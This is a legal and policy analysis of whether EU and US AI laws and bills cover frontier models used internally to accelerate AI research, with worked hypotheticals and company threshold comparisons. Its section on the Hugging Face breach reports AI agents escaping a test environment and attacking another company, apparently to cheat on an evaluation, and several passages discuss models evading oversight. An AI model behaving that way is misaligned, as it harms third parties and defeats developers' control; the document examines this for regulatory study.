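The European Commission's questions and answers of December 2024, citing Recital 97, also exclude general-purpose models with systemic risk from the exception. For a model above the 10^25 threshold, it would then not matter whether the research was essential to a product. This is the clearest official support for covering a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

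The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 repeat the rule on models that a company builds into its own systems. They also give examples of placing a model on the market, none of which involves a model that helps to build other models. One example is a company's internal use of a model where that use is essential to what the company supplies to others or affects people's rights in the Union. The examples are illustrative, and the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment. But because this example does not mention systemic risk, a company could infer that inessential internal use is always outside the act, even for a powerful model.

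The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same test for internal processes. It doesn't explain what "essential" means for an AI company's research.

### The case for coverage and the case against

Pistillo's argument for coverage assumes that the company has put the agent into service for its own use in the Union, and that a court would rely on Recital 97 when deciding whether the model inside the agent has been placed on the market. The first assumption is fairly secure if staff in the Union use the agent for real work.

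The second argument is more vulnerable because it relies on Recital 97. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law, but they cannot override its articles. Pistillo himself relies on this rule to reject a broad research exemption in another recital. An opponent could argue that the articles define placing on the market as supply on the Union market, and that a company that gives a model to its own staff has arguably not supplied it to anyone. Pistillo can reasonably answer that the recital only clarifies what counts as supply, but this answer depends on a court finding the articles unclear enough to need clarification.

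Stijn Huijts of the law firm Geradin Partners disagrees. According to PYMNTS's summary of his article, he argues that internal research models and pre-release testing are generally outside the act, so incidents in controlled test environments may not be covered. His argument is strong for testing, which Article 2(8) expressly exempts. For a model that staff already use every day, it assumes that internal use is still a stage before the market, however long it lasts and however much work the model does.

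Pistillo and Huijts could therefore agree about an unfinished model in a test environment, but they would disagree about the agent in Paris, which has gone from being tested to doing the company's work.

Both sides can also appeal to the act's purpose. Pistillo points out that if the act excluded internal general-purpose models, it would oddly apply to internal systems built on less capable models but not to those built on the most capable ones. This is less odd than it sounds, because the act imposes heavy duties on few internal systems of either kind unless their use is high-risk. His better evidence is Recital 110, which lists models "training other models" among the sources of systemic risk, so the lawmakers had something like this danger in mind. But a released model can also train others, so the recital does not show that they meant to cover models before release.

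Opponents can point to duties that make little sense for a secret model. A developer must publish a summary of the training content of every model it places on the market, which would reveal that the model exists. It must also prepare information for other companies that want to build the model into their products, but no other company can do this with an internal model. Critics of secrecy may welcome the disclosure, but these duties suggest that lawmakers were thinking mainly about models with outside users.

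If staff in the Union use a model above 10^25 operations for product research, the slightly better reading seems to be that the Act covers it. Recital 97 directly addresses a company's use of a model in its own systems, and according to the Commission's questions and answers, the internal-process exception does not apply to such models. But the Commission's documents do not bind the Court of Justice, and a company that contested its duties would have a serious case.

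### A released model and a stronger unreleased one

Many developers will sell one model and use a better one internally. Whether the duties attached to the first model extend to the second depends on how the developer made the second.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same developer counts as part of the same model. Suppose a company releases a model in January. By June it has used further reinforcement learning to make the model much better at research, and it gives this version only to its staff. The June version is legally the same model, which is already on the market, so the dispute about internal use does not arise. If the model has systemic risk, the company must continue to assess and reduce its risks, including those of the June version.

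If the June model instead comes from a new pre-training run, the January release does not affect whether the Act covers it, and the company is in the same position as the one in Paris. The Act could therefore clearly cover only one of two research models that are equally capable and do the same work. A company could start a new pre-training run to avoid its duties, although it would be more likely to do so for ordinary technical reasons.

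If the company plans to release a new model above 10^25 operations, it may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. The Commission could therefore know that the model exists, and roughly how much compute it took, while the company is using it for research. The Commission also expects the company to assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, which begins long before release.

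This works less well if the company says it will never release the model, because it can then argue that it is not the provider of a model on the Union market and has nothing to notify. The duty would depend partly on the company's plans, which outsiders can't check and which may change after training. A company might also announce a release and then postpone it for a year.

Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR report that found companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

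### The Code of Practice

The act gives developers general duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can meet them. The code's safety and security chapter deals with research acceleration more directly than any other part of the European regime. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk, so a developer that signs the code has to consider this ability when it assesses a covered model.

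The code also requires a detailed report on each covered model. Under the provisions Pistillo quotes, the developer must describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe in general terms the techniques and assets, including other AI systems, that it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. These descriptions could show a regulator that AI has taken over part of the research, but the provisions do not require the developer to report how much faster the research has become.

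The main problem is timing, because a signatory owes its report when it places the model on the market. If the company first uses the model internally for five months and the act does not treat this as placing it on the market, the Commission gets the report after those five months of research. If internal use does count, the report is due around the time the research agent goes into service. The outcome of the dispute about Recital 97 therefore also determines whether the report can serve as an early warning.

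Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before the report, and may continue developing or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must also reassess a model when it changes materially, which is the duty that acceleration is most likely to trigger. But the developer itself decides whether a change is material, and if the model is unreleased, nobody outside the company may know that it had to decide.

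### Developers A, B and C

The table assumes that each developer's staff use its best model in the Union.

| Developer | If internal use counts as placing on the market | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full duties on its newest model begin when staff put it to work | Full duties begin at release, with notification and some risk assessment earlier |
| B | Full duties on its only model | No duties |
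| C | Full duties on its best model | Duties on its older model only, unless both models come from the same pre-training run |

Developer A sells its products in Europe, so the act covers it under either interpretation. The stronger version of the critique, that the law never binds the developer, is therefore wrong. A could still gain time from the narrow interpretation. The Commission should know from A's notification that a large new model is coming, but it would not get the detailed report until A had finished its period of exclusive use. Even under the broad interpretation, A's research could speed up greatly after the model went into service without triggering a new duty, apart from reassessment if the model itself changed.

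Whether the act covers Developer B depends first on where its staff work. If they are all in California and send no results to Europe, B is outside the act on either reading, however large its model. If they work in Paris, B is covered only if a court accepts Pistillo's argument from Recital 97. B also has no product, so its research is not essential for providing one. B could claim the internal-process exception on that basis, unless a court adopted the Commission's view that models with systemic risk do not qualify.

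B also has the best case for the scientific exemption. It uses its model only for research and sells nothing, so it could argue that it is doing science. A court might answer that a company with $3 billion of investors' money is working towards a product, even if it has not yet chosen one. But if B never releases anything, the stronger reading of the critique could well apply to it.

Developer C clearly has duties for the older model it sells. Its best model, which it uses for research, is above the European compute threshold. If C made that model by training the older one further, the duties already cover it as part of the same model. If the best model came from a separate pre-training run, the duties for the older model do not extend to it, and C's duties for it depend on Recital 97. C could avoid the dispute over that recital by letting only staff outside the Union use the best model and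 its results. C would find it hard to claim the scientific exemption, because it sells models and its research leads to new ones.

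## Deployment and internal use in American statutes and bills

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all define "deploy", and under those definitions a company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it. The European question is harder, and a court may one day have to decide whether such a company has placed its model on the market. All three American texts also contain separate clauses on internal use, so American law does impose some duties before release. It is less clear whether faster research triggers any of those duties.

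### What counts as deployment

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. The FRONTIER Act adds only that this must happen in interstate or foreign commerce.

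All three texts exclude from deployment access that a company gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model itself, so an outside laboratory can test an unreleased model without triggering any duty. The exclusion does not cover work on other models. A company would be deploying its model if it lent it to a partner that used it to design a different model, but not if the company's own staff used it for the same work. The definitions don't mention affiliates, so it is unclear whether members of a corporate group could share a research model without deploying it.

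The definition determines when the public gets a transparency report, because a developer must publish one only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. If Developer A uses a new model for research for eight months and then releases it, the report is not due until the release.

New York's legislature originally chose a broader definition. As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to third parties. It made exceptions for developing the model and for evaluating it "or other frontier models". Only the evaluation exception mentioned other models, so a company that used one model to build another would probably have been deploying the first, even if no outsider had access to it.

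That company would have needed a published safety protocol before it started. It could not have used the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol would also have had to include tests of whether the model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk. This testing requirement is closer to covering research acceleration than anything in the present statutes, although it concerned how dangerous the next model would be, not how soon it would arrive.

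The final version dropped all of this in favour of California's wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. One argument for the narrower definition is that engineers usually start using a model while they are still testing it, so a law that treats every use as deployment could require a finished protocol before anyone knows what the model can do. Kwon and Casper accept that a rule of this kind could burden legitimate research.

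### A bill that binds developers but prohibits only release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the clearest example of broad coverage combined with a narrow trigger. It covers any developer who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. But its trigger is deployment, which it defines as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer".

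The bill would require every covered developer to take part in a federal evaluation programme and, on request, to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its system. That penalty is a serious threat to a company that sells access to its models, but not to one that never plans to release anything. Kwon and Casper therefore conclude that the bill has no means of enforcement against a system that stays in-house.

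That may go slightly too far. *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legisletter, describes a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating the section that contains both the duty to take part and the ban. If the fine applies to both, a company with no customers could still be fined for ignoring the department's request.

The department would still have to know which companies to ask. To establish that the bill covers a company, it would need facts such as how much compute the company used and what its systems do, but it could not demand those facts until it had established coverage. Unless a whistleblower came forward or the company released the system, a company could run a powerful internal system for years before anyone asked about it. New York partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register, but Kwon and Casper note that registration identifies the developers,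 not the systems they use internally.

### The clauses on internal use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. The table gives their operative words.

| Duty | Operative words | Who owes it | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessments and safeguards | "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally" | Large developers | When the developer makes the decision |
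| Assessment and management of internal risk | "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" | Large developers | As the developer's framework provides |
| Confidential summary to the state | "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | "whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model" | All frontier developers | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |

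All of these duties apply even if a model has not been released. The clause on internal risk explicitly covers "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", a danger that is most likely to arise inside a company. Large developers must also describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.

The review and the management of internal risk both depend on the developer's published safety framework. The statutes require a company to describe how it approaches the review and then to do what it has described, but they do not directly order it to review a model. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million under the RAISE Act for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one. New York tries to counter this by requiring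 the description to be "in detail", words that California's statute lacks.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, drops the word "extensively". A large developer's framework would have to cover the decision "whether to internally utilize such model", which seems to include the first internal use. The bill has no separate framework item on internal risk, but it keeps the quarterly summaries. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's internal use if the Secretary finds that the use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensed outside assessors of very large developers would also cover internal use, and would have to report within seven days if they found that new capabilities had invalidated their earlier conclusions.

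### Whether acceleration sets off any of them

The word "extensively" comes closest to a trigger based on the use of AI in research. Kwon and Casper suggest that it could refer to several things, including how long or how much a company uses a model, how far it integrates the model into its systems, and how heavily it relies on the output. These measures can give different dates. Suppose 20 engineers try a new model in March, 400 use it daily in April, and by June it runs as research agents on half the company's chips. The use might have become extensive in April if measured by headcount and in June if measured by compute. If people still check everything the model produces, the company might argue that it never relies on the model.

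Under any of these meanings, the clause would cover something relevant, because a company can't speed up its research much with a model it hardly uses. But the review is part of the decision to use a model extensively, which a company may make only once. If Developer A makes that decision in April, its research could triple in speed by September without another decision. A company may never make such a decision at all, since a model can pass gradually from experiment to routine use.

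The other duties on internal use depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which does not mention the pace of research. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

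A lawyer could still argue that research acceleration matters under the definition, which covers a developer's "use" of a frontier model and harm from an incident involving "a frontier model". These need not be the same model. If a research agent helps build a successor that can assist with a biological weapon, the company's use of the agent could materially contribute to deaths from that weapon. A company that accepted this reading would have to consider, when assessing internal use, how quickly its agents are advancing work toward such a successor.

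This reading fits the statute's wording, but the statute doesn't clearly require a company to adopt it. It also fails if the successor is efficient enough to need fewer than 10^26 operations, because it is then not a frontier model. New York's original act would have covered some of these smaller models, namely those that a company had distilled from a frontier model (trained on its output to have similar abilities) at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

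Faster research should also mean that a company changes its models more often, so a duty triggered by modifications could in principle respond to acceleration. But under the state laws, each large developer describes for itself how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March the system may be much more capable, but no disclosure is due if the company's criteria treat each adjustment as minor.

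Even strict criteria would not help with an unreleased model, because the transparency report is due only when the company deploys the modified version. The FRONTIER Act goes further by defining a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed". On a literal reading, a company could retrain an unreleased model until it was twice as good at research without that counting as a substantial modification. The bill directs the under secretary to write more detailed criteria, but those criteria would have to stay within that definition.

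The summaries are due at fixed intervals, regardless of how fast research moves. The framework review is annual, so if research moves three times as fast as before, each review comes after what used to be three years of progress. In California, a large developer can specify a different reasonable schedule for the summaries itself, while New York and the FRONTIER Act require the regulator's agreement. None of the three lets the regulator demand summaries more often because research has sped up.

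SB 53 also mentions "written updates, as appropriate", which might mean that a developer should send an extra summary when something important changes, or just as easily that it should tell the state when its schedule changes. Both state laws require a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that made no assessment during a quarter could claim it had nothing to send. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring a summary of "an" assessment, which assumes that one exists.

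The summaries would reflect research acceleration if it increased catastrophic risk, since an honest assessment would then change and the state would read about it within three months. This is the best argument against the weaker reading of the critique, that no duty changes as research speeds up. But it depends on how each company assesses risk. One company might treat a threefold increase in pace as a major risk while another left it out, and both could comply with the law. Kwon and Casper add that the state receives only summaries, without the underlying data, and cannot independently verify them.

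### What regulators do with the summaries

California has set up a channel for developers to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially. The governor's Office of Emergency Services gives instructions on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's equivalent reporting duties don't begin until 2027.

The public has little chance of learning how California uses the summaries. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report need not cover the summaries. The statute also lets the office send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not address sharing the summaries. So if three companies reported in the same quarter that AI had taken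 over most of their research, the office might not know whether it could warn anyone.

New York has fewer restrictions. Its office can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Its annual report, which begins in 2028, must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore describe a general acceleration across the industry, as long as it did not reveal trade secrets.

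Enforcement is hard to observe too. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Outsiders could at least examine the safety report OpenAI had published on that model, but they would have no such document for a model that a company did not release.

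### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a secure testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. According to KQED, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Mission Local reports that 700 AI agents took part.

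The breach is a good test of the incident clause because it began inside one company and clearly harmed another. SB 53 was in force at the time, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, said at a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, also reports that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules.

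The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

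Press accounts of the breach mention no deaths or injuries and no damage near $1 billion. That leaves deception, which is harder to rule out. The models were being tested on cybersecurity skills, and the test was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. Whether they deceived OpenAI or only got past its controls depends on exactly what they did. Someone would also have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory reporting under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. That seems to describe the text of the laws better than Snow's flat answer does.

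The New York act was not yet in force, and its final definition of an incident matches California's. The act's original version would probably have required a report, because it covered a critical failure of technical controls that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would also have been more likely to apply, because it counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident without requiring injury, although it does not define the phrase.

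The breach did affect other duties under SB 53, mostly out of public view. OpenAI's framework has to cover the risk that models get around oversight. If OpenAI assessed the risk from its internal use of these models, it had to send the state a summary on its usual schedule. However, it could argue that testing a model is not "internal use", which the statute does not define. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules because of a months-long breakout by its agents before the hack. If the rewrite materially changes its framework, OpenAI must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on the unreleased model.

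According to CNA, no broad federal rule requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, although public companies must report cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors. Members of Congress have since introduced a bill on incident reporting. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

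An incident clause that may not cover an attack on another company's servers will certainly not cover an unannounced doubling in the pace of research. The breach became public because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it, days before OpenAI disclosed its part. Faster research has no outside victim to notice it, so the public would learn of it only if the company disclosed it, a whistleblower came forward or the law required a report.

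### Developers A, B and C

Developer A owes every duty in the table, including for models it has not released, so the stronger version of the critique, that the law never binds the developer, is wrong for A. The weaker version is mostly right, because tripling the speed of A's research would not make any report due sooner. It would change the content of the next summary only if A's own assessment method treated pace as a source of risk.

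Under the two state laws, the only clause on internal use that applies to Developer B is the one on incident reporting, because B has no revenue and so is not a large developer. Yet these clauses should matter most for B, which uses its only model purely for research.

Other drafts would have treated B differently. B would probably have met the spending threshold in New York's original act, $100 million of compute for training frontier models, and its research use of the model would probably have counted as deployment. The Risk Evaluation Act would require B to give the Department of Energy its code and weights on request, but the ban on deployment would not affect it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would also cover B, since it applies to every frontier developer, but the Secretary would first need evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk inside B, which sends the government no regular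 reports.

Developer C's best model is below the American compute threshold, so the clauses on internal use do not apply to C, no matter how much of C's research the model does. C could also release the model without publishing a transparency report.

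## Triggers that name acceleration itself

The American clauses on internal use don't mention the pace of research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do mention it in their safety policies, and two bills introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require some developers to report models that can automate AI research. The wording of these policies and bills gives some idea of how a trigger based on acceleration would work.

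### The companies' thresholds

A company's safety policy names thresholds and describes the precautions the company will take if its models reach them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

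Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets separate thresholds for the work a model can do and the rate of AI progress. A model reaches "automation level 1" if it can do all the work of any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches "acceleration level 1" if the company has used it to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

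The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

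| Company | Task a model can do | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers | Twice the baseline rate |
| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months |

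The rate-based thresholds are closer to what critics want, because research can speed up long before AI replaces a whole research staff. If AI did most of Anthropic's research much faster and people still did the rest, the company might well reach the rate-based threshold but not the task-based one.

Google DeepMind's rate threshold has a different weakness, since a model reaches it only after progress has sped up. The company therefore sets "alert thresholds" slightly earlier. It also says it may test models more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety margin is no longer adequate. The statutes lack this kind of response to pace, although the company can choose whether to test more often.

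Reaching a threshold has modest consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which include ambitious security research and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Google DeepMind requires internal approval before it uses a model that has reached the threshold to automate AI research, but not before it develops the model further. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical level, even if it has no plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version did not specify those safeguards.

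### How the thresholds have changed

Anthropic has revised its threshold several times since the start of 2025. In March 2025 it separated two levels, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration in progress. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

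Anthropic's present policy has no entry-level threshold, so AI must now meet a much harder test, replacing the whole research staff. A separate threshold covers misaligned AI systems that a company relies on heavily, including to build their successors. Anthropic also says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research might make sense.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that by doubling the rate of progress it meant the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers. Readers had pointed out that the phrase could mean either. Doubling researchers' productivity would be a much lower bar, and Anthropic's staff estimated that they had already passed it.

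Google DeepMind's latest revision merged its section on automated research with the one on misaligned models, but its list of changes includes no new definition of either research threshold. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has said it is rewriting its safety rules.

The companies decide for themselves whether they have reached these thresholds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but that OpenAI's published safety report on the model named no outside evaluator for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI's framework doesn't explain what would make an AI scientist "superhuman". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google DeepMind's policy relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

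A dispute about cyber risk shows how hard it can be to hold a company to its own wording. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported that the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. People who knew what the models had done could still disagree about whether it met the threshold.

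SB 53 could make such promises legally binding, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish under it. But Anthropic's policy says the company addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document, so an attorney general who wanted to enforce the doubling threshold would first have to show that the separate document also includes it.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a national security memorandum under President Biden directed the Commerce Department to focus on testing several AI capabilities, including the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477) would go further by requiring developers to report this ability. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on June 25, 2026.

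Under the bill, a developer must report evidence that a covered model "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, development, evaluation, engineering or improvement. This includes acceleration that could greatly shorten the time until more capable systems arrive. The duty applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that such developments could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The developer then has seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

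Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to set thresholds, based on capability or other factors, to determine which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety and should be covered by the law. The bill has no minimum for compute or revenue, and a model doesn't have to be released to be covered. The Secretary could therefore designate Developer B, which has no customers, and Developer C, whose best model is below the compute threshold in the other American laws.

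To do so, the Secretary would need to know about them or write a rule that works without that knowledge. If the rule covered every model that could complete certain research tasks, B would have to test its model and work out that it was covered. A rule that named particular models would not cover B's until someone told the department about it. The bill doesn't require registration, and the Secretary can demand records only to check compliance.

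The rule might also make the report redundant, because the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model can do the things developers have to report. If a model comes under the law because it can automate research, its developer may already have something to report on the day of designation.

### What "unprompted" could mean

"Unprompted" is the hardest word in the clause to interpret, and the bill doesn't define it. Research agents normally work on instructions. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to make some training code run faster. If "unprompted" means that nobody gave the model an instruction, the agent's work would never count, however much it did after that request.

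A court would probably look for a meaning that gives the clause some effect. The word could refer to a model that goes beyond its instructions, for example by redesigning a training method when asked only to fix a bug. It could mean that the model needs only a general goal and works out the steps itself. Or it could mean that the ability was discovered during ordinary work rather than in a test the developer designed to elicit it.

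The last reading has some support elsewhere in the bill. The clause on models that evade human control excludes behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to elicit it. The drafters might have wanted a similar limit for automated research, but they used different words. They also left "unprompted" out of the clauses on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which cover capabilities that "could" materially help an attacker. The contrast suggests they wanted a stricter test for automated research, but it doesn't show how strict.

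The public evidence from 2026 gives different results under each reading.

| Meaning of "unprompted" | Evidence from 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without any instruction | No clear public case | No report |
| Beyond the instruction | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but to cheat on a test, not to improve AI | Probably no report |
| With only a general goal | Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's research from high-level prompts | Report, if the other conditions hold |
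| Outside a test designed to bring out the ability | Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged | Report, if the other conditions hold |

The two stricter readings would limit the clause to models that act on their own initiative. Such behaviour deserves a report, but the bill's clause on evading human control may already cover much of it. More importantly, under either reading a company could use agents that only follow instructions to triple the pace of its research, without having to report it.

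The broader readings cover the right companies but may do little to show when their research speeds up. The clause applies to models that can "accelerate or automate" research, so a developer may have to report automation that has not made its research faster. A model needs to do this for only one of the listed activities, which include engineering. On that reading, a model that writes most of a company's code qualifies even if the company still spends most of its time waiting for experiments.

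"Materially" sets a minimum that the bill doesn't define. A model that makes research 5 percent faster might be material to a company that spends billions on research. If so, every leading company's best models probably qualified before Moran introduced the bill, and almost every later model will qualify too. The Commerce Department would receive a report that each new model could help with AI research, but would learn little from it.

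Such reports could still be useful. The department would learn that an unreleased model existed, and the Secretary could require developers to report the share of research that AI does or the computing power that research agents use. Developers would also have to send supplements as "additional material information" became available, which might include a sudden increase in the pace of research. But this would again leave open what counts as material.

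### What the developer has to know

The seven days begin when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. Somebody usually discovers the theft of a model on a particular day, but there may be no such day for research acceleration. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose sharply over six months in 2026, and the company would have had trouble saying in which week the increase became material.

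The bill's wording also seems to require an actual belief. A developer that never measures the effect of AI on its research can claim to have no belief about it. A court might conclude that the developer must have believed an obvious fact, but the bill would cover such a developer more clearly if it added "or should have known".

Suspicion might not be enough to start the seven days either. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its own framework cautiously, announcing without waiting for proof that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model. But being unable to rule something out is weaker than reasonably believing it has happened. If OpenAI said the same about automated research, it could still argue that the seven days had not begun.

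The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the development "could have serious implications" for national security or public safety. Anthropic would find it hard to deny afterwards that it foresaw such implications, because its policy says that automated AI research alone could accelerate progress to the point where the other threats it lists develop very quickly. Developer B, which publishes nothing, could deny it more easily. The condition therefore puts more pressure on companies that discuss the danger openly.

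The Secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million for a violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that filed 60 days late could owe up to $120 million.

In return, the bill limits how officials can use a report. They may use it to respond to a risk or to check compliance with the reporting law itself, but not as evidence in other cases against the developer or "to regulate" the developer. Companies will report more readily if they don't expect a report to lead to a lawsuit or a new rule. But the limits also mean a report of acceleration would probably not trigger heavier duties, such as an outside audit, under another law.

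If the bill passes, the Secretary could fix many of the clause's problems without new legislation. The Secretary must write rules that minimise unnecessary ambiguity, and may add other capabilities or incidents to the list by rule. For example, a rule could require a report when agents given only a general goal do a certain share of a developer's research. That would be clearer than the statute, but it would still measure automation rather than the pace of research.

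### The Senate's contract clause

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), would instead require the Defense Department to put a reporting clause in its contracts with companies that supply it with frontier AI models. The Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier models.

The bill would require contractors to report "materially concerning model behavior" that they had not already disclosed. Its examples include "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems", alongside deception and help with chemical or biological weapons. An agent that automates research when a researcher tells it to could count, because the word "unprompted" does not appear.

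| Element | H.R. 9477 | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers the Commerce Secretary designates | Companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department |
| What they report | Unprompted ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research | Materially concerning behaviour, including automated AI research |
| When the seven days begin | When the developer knows or reasonably believes it has happened | When the contractor discovers behaviour that official guidance lists or that a reasonable person would probably consider material |
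| Help with interpretation | Guidelines within 180 days | Guidance with examples within 90 days, with updates |

The Senate bill has the better test for materiality because it depends on what a reasonable person would think. A contractor couldn't excuse itself by saying it considered the behaviour unimportant. The contractor would still have to discover the behaviour first. The required examples would also help, and the department could update them as research methods changed.

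The contract clause would cover any model that the contractor develops, not only the one it sells to the department. If Developer A had a contract for an older model, it would have to report concerning behaviour by the newest model in its own research. The clause would not cover Developer B, which has no customers and so has no contract. It would cover Developer C only if C sold the department a model that the Secretary considered a frontier model. A company could avoid the duty by turning down military work, although a large contract might be hard to refuse.

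The exception for behaviour a contractor has already disclosed makes this closer to a one-time notice. Once A had told the department that its agents automate AI research, it could argue that doing so three times as fast was not new behaviour. The department could answer that the speedup was itself material, and the contractor must send updates when it has "material new information". Guidance that set a minimum size for reportable changes would settle this.

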